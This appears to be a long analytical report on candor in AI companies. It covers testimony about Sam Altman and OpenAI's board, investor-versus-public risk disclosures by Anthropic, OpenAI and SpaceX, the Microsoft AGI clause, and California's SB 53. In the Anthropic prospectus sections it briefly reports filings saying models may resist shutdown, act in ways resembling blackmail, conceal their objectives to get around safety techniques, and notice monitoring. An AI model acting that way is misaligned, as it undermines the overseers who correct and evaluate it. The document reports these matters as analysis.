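The third dispute concerns what Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She testified in a recorded deposition that he had said the legal department did not think a new model, GPT-4 Turbo according to the *New Yorker*, needed to go before the safety panel. Asked whether his statement was true, she answered "No". Futurism's *Under Oath* calls this perhaps the most striking part of her evidence.

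Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department. She testified that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", and called the difference a "misalignment" between the two men, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. "Misalignment" is milder than "lie" and leaves room for a misunderstanding. Murati was under oath, but her account of Kwon's view is secondhand.

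Sutskever told the directors about the incident and described it as a lie. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, he admitted that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

### The startup fund

OpenAI set up a fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and Altman legally owned it until the spring of 2024. According to Fortune, Toner said on the podcast that Altman had not told the board that he owned the fund, while claiming to have no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

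Nobody disputes that Altman owned the fund, only whether he told the directors and whether it mattered. If he could not profit from the fund, his claim to have no financial interest may have been accurate. The directors would still have wanted to know, since their job was to judge whether his investments conflicted with OpenAI's interests.

Altman seems to have been more open about other conflicts. He and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion, a nuclear fusion company from which OpenAI was considering buying energy. Zilis disliked the deal, but testified that the board knew about both men's interests and that neither of them voted on it (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). According to The Standard, Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright with the new board and had sent it a note listing his conflicts. Taylor joined too late to know what Altman had told the old board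 about the fund.

The trial also revealed a conflict of interest involving another director, Brockman. House Oversight Committee (2026), in a letter asking Altman about his outside investments, noted evidence that Brockman held stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a share of Altman's family fund. If he already held them in 2023, he had a financial interest in Altman's investments while he was supposed to help oversee Altman.

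### Sutskever's memo

In the fall of 2023, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination". He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman.

Sutskever said the outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots after he told them his concerns. He did not send the memo to Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks.

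The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests, because most or all of the screenshots came from one person, Murati. She also told Sutskever that Altman had lost his earlier job running the startup investor Y Combinator for similar behavior. She had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with him. Sutskever named several colleagues whom the directors might want to interview, but he could not say whether anyone had done so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people involved himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

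His idea of lying was also fairly broad. One of his examples was that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That might be deceit, or it might be a manager avoiding confrontation by letting each person hear what they want.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before he acted. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board shrank from nine members at the start of 2023 to six by July, which reduced the number of votes needed to dismiss Altman from five to four. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a friendly board more. Sutskever's testimony suggests that the chief executive's subordinates may tell such a board less, a drawback the model leaves out.

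### Murati's complaint was about management

Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to stay. She said he was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things. Asked whether she had thought he was honest by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and said, "Not always," according to The Standard. She had raised similar problems with Altman directly in a document dated September 30, 2022. In it, she complained that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing disorder, and asked him to bring his concerns to her instead of letting her hear them from others.

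She described her criticism as "completely management related", according to Field. By her account, disorder worried her more than any danger from the technology. Management and safety are hard to separate in the case of GPT-4 Turbo, because a chief executive who gives colleagues conflicting accounts of whether a model needs a safety review creates problems for both. But her testimony doesn't support the idea that she helped oust Altman because she thought OpenAI's models were unsafe.

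The outside directors took the evidence more seriously. Toner testified that they had seen "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In recorded testimony, McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

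Toner also has a personal grievance. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, and that by then the directors were already talking seriously about firing him. Sutskever confirmed that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point. When he confirmed this, he did not say that Altman had lied to him about it.

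### Why did staff and investors side with Altman?

Brockman resigned in protest on the day the board dismissed Altman. Two days later, Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, announced that it would hire both men to lead a new research team, according to Fortune (2023). More than 750 employees, the vast majority of the staff, then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed.

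The directors had given these people little reason to agree with them. "Not consistently candid" could have meant anything from fraud to a minor oversight. Their evidence came largely from two executives, and publishing it might have exposed both as sources. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, pressed them for a fuller justification even though she had helped build their case. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize how much she could influence them.

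Employees and investors also had different interests from the board. The nonprofit's directors were supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. Many employees owned a share in the business and expected to sell some of it in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. If Altman hid ChatGPT's launch from the directors, he made it harder for them to oversee him, but the launch had made the investors' stakes more valuable.

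Microsoft's offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave. Someone who resigned alone would have given up a good job and probably achieved nothing, but someone who left with 700 colleagues could expect to do similar work at Microsoft. Once most people had signed, staying would have meant working for a company with hardly any staff. A signature on the letter is therefore weak evidence of whether the person thought Altman had been honest with the board.

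Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all of their direct dealings. Achiam and the directors could both be right, because an executive may be more open with staff than with directors, who can dismiss him.

The directors made matters worse during the weekend. When executives told them OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever, who disagreed with her. He also testified that the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which he opposed. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

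Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. He testified at the trial that he changed sides to try to save the company, so his reversal doesn't show that he had stopped believing the memo. He also blamed the board's inexperience for what he called a rushed process. He is an unusual witness because some of his interests favored OpenAI. He still had a financial stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

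### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal and oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023). The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review that was about 400 words long.

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

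Both sides can find support in the summary of WilmerHale's review. The firm concluded that the board's announcement had "accurately recounted" its reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them. But the summary does not say whether he had misled them, and it discusses none of the four disputes above. Nor does it contradict Toner's claims about the safety panel, because directors can lose trust in someone who misinforms them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

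OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted, and a written report may not exist. An anonymous summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman and OpenAI*, describes only oral briefings to directors who had been selected after consultation with Altman. Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to protect the new directors, testified that he knew of nothing that cast doubt on Taylor's or Summers's independence. But the people who received the findings had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot check their summary against the findings.

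### The SEC's inquiry

The SEC investigated whether investors had also been misled. It subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023 and sought internal records from current and former directors and officials, including Altman's communications, according to Fitzgerald's *SEC investigating whether Sam Altman misled OpenAI investors, report says* (2024). The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the inquiry in February 2024.

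Lying to directors is not normally securities fraud, but a chief executive who does so may give investors the same false account, and investors were then buying OpenAI employees' shares. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's account of the *Journal* report, the SEC's inquiry continued while OpenAI pitched that sale. People familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's announcement, and one of them said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading.

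No outcome of the SEC's inquiry has become public. The SEC often closes inquiries without announcing it, so it may not have found a strong case, but that is a guess. In May 2026, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company goes public. They were worried about reported overlaps between Altman's investments and OpenAI's business partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

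### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He wanted Altman removed and about $150 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI denied making any such promise and said Musk was trying to weaken a competitor to his own AI company.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the directors' evidence to try to persuade jurors not to believe Altman, although nobody in the case was suing over the duty of candor to the board. While cross-examining Altman, Molo cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. Several had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing AI companies. But Murati and Sutskever had put their complaints in writing while they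 were still senior executives at OpenAI.

Altman rejected the accusations. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also said he generally withdrew from decisions where he might have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the attacks "character assassination". These responses defended Altman's honesty in general but left the directors' specific complaints largely unanswered.

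On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman had been candid with his board.

### The dispute was not about forecasts

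Toner denied that the board dismissed Altman because of a technical advance, and WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a reason. Many outsiders assumed in 2023 that a breakthrough had frightened the directors. The day before his dismissal, Altman had told a conference that he had recently been in the room for a major advance. Reuters then reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery.

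None of the four main disputes was about what AI would be able to do, or when.

| Disputed account | Who was allegedly misled | Main testimony | What could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | The board | Sworn, from two directors | Messages to directors before the launch |
| Approval of GPT-4 features | The board | Unsworn interview and journalists' accounts | The safety panel's decisions |
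| GPT-4 Turbo's review | Murati | Sworn, from Murati | Kwon's messages and his own account |
| Ownership of the startup fund | The board | Unsworn interview | Board papers and conflict disclosures |

This doesn't show that Altman's forecasts to the board were candid. Each row concerns whether something had happened, which a director could check. Toner allegedly caught the error about GPT-4 by asking for documents. But if Altman had told the directors that a far more capable model was two years away while privately expecting it in one, they could not have discovered this from an approval form.

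The disputes about safety reviews are still relevant to what directors know about a model's capabilities. Outside directors can't test a model, so they rely on a panel that can. If the chief executive tells them the panel has approved a feature when it hasn't, they will believe that experts have examined its risks and found them acceptable. They would then have less reason to ask what the model can do.

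## Do AI companies tell investors the same thing they tell the public?

OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman disagreed about past events, but much of what AI companies say about progress and danger concerns the future, so it can't be checked against records. Outsiders can still compare what a company tells investors with what it tells the public, and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus provides a lot of material for that comparison.

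Board papers are not public, so these comparisons cover only what companies told investors and the public. They can't show whether the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI heard the same story as investors.

Many of the differences are also less serious than they look. Two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same thing at the same time and cannot both be true. A chief executive who talks about curing diseases in a sales pitch and about catastrophe in an essay may sincerely believe either could happen. A prospectus also tends to sound drier than an essay because lawyers check it line by line, knowing the company is liable for material errors.

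### What Anthropic tells investors about catastrophe

On a podcast in 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% to 25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilization, including through people misusing AI or countries fighting over it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes this range more narrowly, as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

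In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan quotes a further warning from the filing that advanced systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but quotes no percentage from it. Anthropic adds that a catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could pay. The company also warned, in a draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), that its models might try to "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranks these warnings among the most extreme in the history of public offerings.

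The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same filing and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it mostly treats misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, as an ordinary engineering problem. On this reading, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and it understates how much it would give up for safety.

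The length of the warnings is the usual reply to Mowshowitz, but it is weak evidence against him. Risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages, by Nolan's count, but those pages also cover competition, a dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation. A short warning about extinction is easy to miss among so many others.

Anthropic's admissions about its own models are better evidence, because few companies trying to sell shares would volunteer them. The company tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Claude writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic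 warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) also reports that models sometimes notice they are being monitored, which makes them harder to assess, and that Anthropic does not know what return its spending on safety will bring.

Anthropic had told the public much the same about misalignment in August. According to Webull, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in that month's risk report.

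Mowshowitz has a stronger point about tone. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that concern about existential risk exists even "within our organization", which only reports what some people think. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, was much blunter in September: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he put the risk at more than 10% within a decade but stressed that current models posed little danger. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a former colleague who had accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers kept going.

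Investors received a warning about extinction, but not the odds that Amodei and Hubinger had given in public, so the two accounts described the same danger with different levels of confidence.

Whether the odds would have mattered to an investor is less obvious than it seems. The offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it may still have to issue, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). If Amodei's disaster wiped out the company, the expected loss would be

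10% × $1.5 trillion = $150 billion,

or $375 billion at the upper end of the range. But a disaster on that scale would ruin most other investments too, so people who believed the figure could not protect themselves by buying different shares. The range also covers AI from every developer. A smaller disaster that courts blamed on Claude would matter more to Anthropic's share price relative to other companies', and the odds of a civilizational catastrophe say little about that.

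Amodei's own use of probabilities isn't entirely consistent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Someone who holds that view can still estimate how those choices will turn out, but the view gives Anthropic's lawyers a defensible reason to leave the number out of what the company tells investors.

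The optimistic parts of the two accounts match closely. In the video Anthropic showed prospective investors, Amodei said that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if Anthropic got things right, and that the company also had to manage the risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay for the general public, begins with a similar hope, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

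### A warning added a week later

During the offering, Anthropic changed how it described the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step.

The company had discussed the subject in public since at least June. In a blog post on June 4, three days after it confidentially submitted its draft prospectus, two of its executives said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. The executives wrote that self-improvement had not arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", as Fortune (2026) reported.

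The October filing was more reserved. Anthropic told investors that it used AI in research and development, that this could create serious safety risks if it greatly accelerated progress, and that it had a policy for monitoring those risks. On November 2 it amended the filing. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, translates the new passage, which made two further admissions:

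- Anthropic had in the past failed to notice promptly that its research had sped up a great deal, and might do so again.
- Its next models might soon cross the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks.

Anthropic said it had concluded that no existing model had crossed the threshold, although it was still evaluating the data. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports the same distinction between current and future models, citing the company's comments to TechCrunch.

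The amendment went further than the public version of the August risk report, which had put the speedup from AI below a factor of two and left out the doubts recorded in the private version. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it had been slow to notice such changes before. The two statements are consistent, because the August figure was about models that existed then and the new warning was mainly about the next ones. But someone who read only the August report would have had less reason to expect the threshold to be reached soon.

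Investors still were not told everything that outsiders knew. METR's evaluators had written that models from July might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. The translated passage gives Anthropic's conclusion that none had, but leaves out METR's disagreement. METR's review was public, though, so the company was hardly hiding it.

It is unclear why Anthropic added the passage. New internal results, METR's October assessment, or a question from SEC staff could have prompted it. The staff's letters to a company normally become public about a month after an offering takes effect, and they may show the reason. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), so buyers at the offering price had 16 days to read the new warning.

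A warning like this can also work as advertising, and IT之家 notes that skeptics may read it that way, since a prospectus is partly a sales document. To an investor, a model that helps build a better model sounds like a reason to buy. After the June post, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, complained that AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American. Anthropic may want investors and legislators to believe the same thing here for different reasons, and Farrell and Gibbons's model suggests that speaking to both at once then does little to discourage exaggeration. Legal liability does more, because Anthropic would be in trouble for inventing progress in a prospectus as well as for hiding it.

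### Calling for a slowdown while planning to speed up

The most serious tension between Anthropic's two accounts is about pace. Amodei wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." A month later, the company told investors how it planned to get ahead. Mowshowitz summarizes the core of the plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. The Straits Times also reports that the company emphasized releasing new models continuously to stay competitive.

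An investor or legislator who read only the essay would expect Anthropic to slow down, but its business plan implies that it will speed up. Both can be honest if "we" in the essay means the whole industry. Anthropic had referred to the whole industry in June, when it said that being able to slow global development would "likely be a good thing", according to To Vima. Fortune described the same post as urging an industrywide pause, which is a stronger position. Anthropic promised to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and competitors whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

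The company had also explained publicly why it would not stop alone. In its scaling policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that this is a change from an earlier version, in which it committed to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic commits to hosting outside evaluators but treats the rest of Amodei's program as work for the industry to do together. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the promise about evaluators in September.

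The November amendment narrows the gap between what Anthropic tells investors and what it tells the public. Anthropic told investors that it did not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a change to its scaling policy to keep people in control of development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's second essay proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. So the company plans to automate most of the self-improvement loop but says it will stop short of automating all of it.

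The two accounts are therefore compatible, but only someone who reads both carefully would see how. Anthropic publicly calls for restraint that it does not expect to practice alone, apart from letting evaluators in. Its chief executive is also asking governments to limit the plan for growth that the company presents to investors. If he succeeds, the law could hold back research that the company says it needs to compete, and shareholders who had not read his essays might be surprised by how hard he had argued for such a law.

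### Grok in SpaceX's prospectus

Elon Musk has also publicly put the odds of AI ending badly at roughly 10% to 20%. In April 2024 he predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within about two years. His company SpaceX now offers xAI's chatbot, Grok, so its prospectus can be compared with his public statements in the same way.

The reported warnings about Grok are far more mundane than Anthropic's. Gizmodo quotes a warning that Grok's brashness and ability to produce "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might damage the company's reputation or drive away users and advertisers. Gizmodo found nothing about people objecting to AI in principle, a risk that Anthropic reportedly raised with investors. Reuters wrote in September, three months after SpaceX listed, that few if any public companies had warned that their technology might cause human extinction. If SpaceX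 gave such a warning, it was not prominent enough for Reuters to treat it as a clear precedent.

This looks like a wider gap than Anthropic's, because Musk gives similar odds but the quoted warnings are much weaker. But SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, and a shareholder might reasonably care more about advertisers leaving X, its social network, than about a risk shared by everyone on Earth. Omitting a risk is also different from denying it. SpaceX would have contradicted Musk if it had told investors that Grok posed no serious danger.

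### What Anthropic told investors privately in 2023

A private pitch deck gives a company more room than a prospectus to tell investors something different.

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained documents that Anthropic had used to raise money. In them, the company said it planned to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. It expected to spend $1 billion on this over 18 months. It said such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

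A month before that report, Anthropic had published an essay about its views on AI safety. In it, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and released the model only once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

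These accounts are in tension, but they do not contradict each other. One describes a company trying not to speed up the field, and the other describes a race whose winner might stay ahead permanently. The sentence in the essay, however, was about publishing research, and Anthropic argued in the same essay that it needed to work with the most advanced models to study their dangers. It also warned the public that progress might be very fast. But it did not give the public its commercial argument, that a company leading in 2025 or 2026 might never lose that lead.

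The prediction has not held up well. Several developers were still competing closely in 2026, and Anthropic treats falling behind as a real possibility in its prospectus. But by then the competitive reasoning had moved from a private deck into a public filing, where legislators could read that the company thought it had to automate its research to keep up. That is an advantage of a public listing that has little to do with fraud.

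### OpenAI's warnings and Altman's dates

OpenAI used to warn investors that they might lose everything. In the agreement for the company in which they held their stakes, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that it could be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The agreement also put the company's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit.

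OpenAI displayed the warning on its website, where both the public and investors could read it. Investors seem not to have taken the comparison with a donation very literally, since they were willing to pay a high price for employees' shares in late 2023. Since the October 2025 reorganization, they have held ordinary shares whose returns OpenAI no longer caps, so an investment now looks much less like a donation.

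Altman's public statements about when AGI or something beyond it will arrive are harder to pin down.

| Date | What Altman said |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence, far beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days" |
| Early January 2025 | OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" |
| Late January 2025 | OpenAI had not built AGI, and people should cut their expectations a hundredfold |
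| August 2025 | AGI was "not a super useful term" |
| October 2025 | OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, a remark he then said he had meant spiritually, not literally |

Most of these statements can be reconciled when taken one at a time. Knowing how to build something is different from having built it, and "a few thousand days" is vague enough to be hard to prove wrong. If it means 2,000 to 3,000 days, it points to some time between early 2030 and late 2032. The exception is the February remark to *Forbes*, which was literally untrue by Altman's own later account. An investor who sued over it would probably have to overcome the protection that *Omnicare* gives sincere opinions, and courts might also dismiss "basically" as puffery.

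The research goals are more useful to outsiders because they have dates. Altman said when announcing them that OpenAI might completely fail, so they were targets rather than promises. But "intern" has no fixed meaning, so OpenAI and a critic could agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether OpenAI met the September 2026 goal. A company that wanted investors and the public to hold it to such a goal would also publish a test for it.

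Money offers a cleaner comparison than AGI does. In late 2025 Altman said publicly that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing infrastructure over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Spread evenly, the public figure works out at

$1.4 trillion ÷ 8 = $175 billion a year,

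or $875 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030. That is well above what investors heard. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because data centers take years to build and spending usually rises toward the end of such a plan. OpenAI may also simply have become more cautious in the months between the two statements. Still, the public had heard the larger number from the chief executive himself, and learned of the smaller one only because a reporter found out what investors were hearing.

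### Did OpenAI delay its listing for safety?

Accounts also differ on why OpenAI decided in September to postpone its share offering past 2026. The National attributed the decision to safety, while EconoTimes later reported that private investors had shown less interest than the company had hoped.

Safety looks like an incomplete explanation for the delay, given the order of events. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar had already given staff the 2027 date in August, so the September announcement only ruled out listing sooner. Delaying a listing also doesn't slow research by itself, particularly if the company raises money elsewhere.

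Safety could still have been a real reason. Altman could have worried that new public shareholders would press for faster releases, or that preparing a prospectus would distract managers during a dangerous period. Companies often have several reasons for a decision and mention the most attractive one. To show that OpenAI misled anyone, a critic would need evidence that safety played no real part, such as minutes showing that the board discussed only demand for the shares, but outsiders don't have the board's minutes.

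The delay also means the public must wait for OpenAI's risk disclosures. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) described the problem of how OpenAI and Anthropic should word the end of civilization as a risk factor. OpenAI's lawyers will face that problem when the company files a prospectus, and readers can then compare its answer with Anthropic's.

### When declaring AGI was worth billions

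Altman's remarks about AGI had few consequences for him, but a formal declaration that it had arrived would have had larger ones, because for several years large sums under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether it had.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's license would cover only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. These terms were meant to keep a commercial partner from controlling a technology that was supposed to benefit everyone. They also gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

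The Information and *Wired* reported that the companies later added a second test in a 2023 agreement. A system would count as "sufficient AGI" if it could generate about $100 billion in profit, the total that early investors could receive under the caps on their returns. *Wired* reported that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could say it had met this test. Accountants can apply a profit test more easily than the charter's definition, but it measures something different. A system could do most human jobs and still fail the profit test because competition had driven prices down.

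| Terms | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board alone | Microsoft's rights to AGI technology |
| Added in 2023 | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement, for the profit test | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to verification by an independent panel of experts | The end of OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, and of Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods |
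| From April 2026 | A declaration no longer affects the payments | Nothing in the revenue share, which runs through 2030 up to a cap |

The clause mattered even though OpenAI never used it. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's license. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI. Musk withdrew that suit and later filed the one that went to trial in 2026. In June 2025 *Wired* reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper that sorted AI systems into five levels of general capability. Some people involved had worried that publishing the paper could make it harder to declare AGI later, because it would commit the company to a scale. OpenAI said the work was not ready and denied holding the paper back to protect the Microsoft contract.

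If the worried staff were right, the contract discouraged OpenAI from telling the public how it measured its own progress, because a scale that would have helped outsiders understand the technology might also have helped Microsoft's lawyers. Economists' models predict this sort of pressure when a single statement reaches two audiences with different interests.

The October 2025 terms addressed the conflict of interest by bringing in people who had no stake in the answer. Under them, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. The revenue share would also end with the panel's confirmation. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so with revenue of $50 billion a year, the payments would come to

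20% × $50 billion = $10 billion a year.

Those terms were in force when Altman told *Forbes* that OpenAI had basically built AGI. If he had meant it literally, OpenAI could have asked the panel to confirm it and tried to stop paying, but it did not declare AGI under the contract. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the magazine that he did not think AGI was close. OpenAI's conduct under the contract was better evidence of its real view than Altman's interview, because experts would have examined a formal claim and Microsoft, with billions at stake, would have opposed it.

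In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of their reason to argue about AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of what its technology can do. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive and runs to 2032. These terms make the partnership easier for investors in either company to value. Because announcing AGI would no longer change the payments, outsiders will learn less from a future announcement than they would have from one made under the old contract.

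## What must AI companies tell the public and regulators about dangerous capabilities?

An AI model can harm people who own no shares in the company that built it, but securities law gives them no claim if the company misled them about the danger. They have long had to depend on general consumer-protection law. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, and the European Union has begun to apply its own rules.

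### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

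- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, however large it is.

Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they may not mislead people about whether they follow it.

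A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive sincerely tells a reporter that none of the company's models could attack the banking system, but has not asked the staff who tested them. The statement would be in good faith but probably not reasonable. Unlike investors suing under Rule 10b-5, California's attorney general would not have to prove recklessness or any connection with a share trade.

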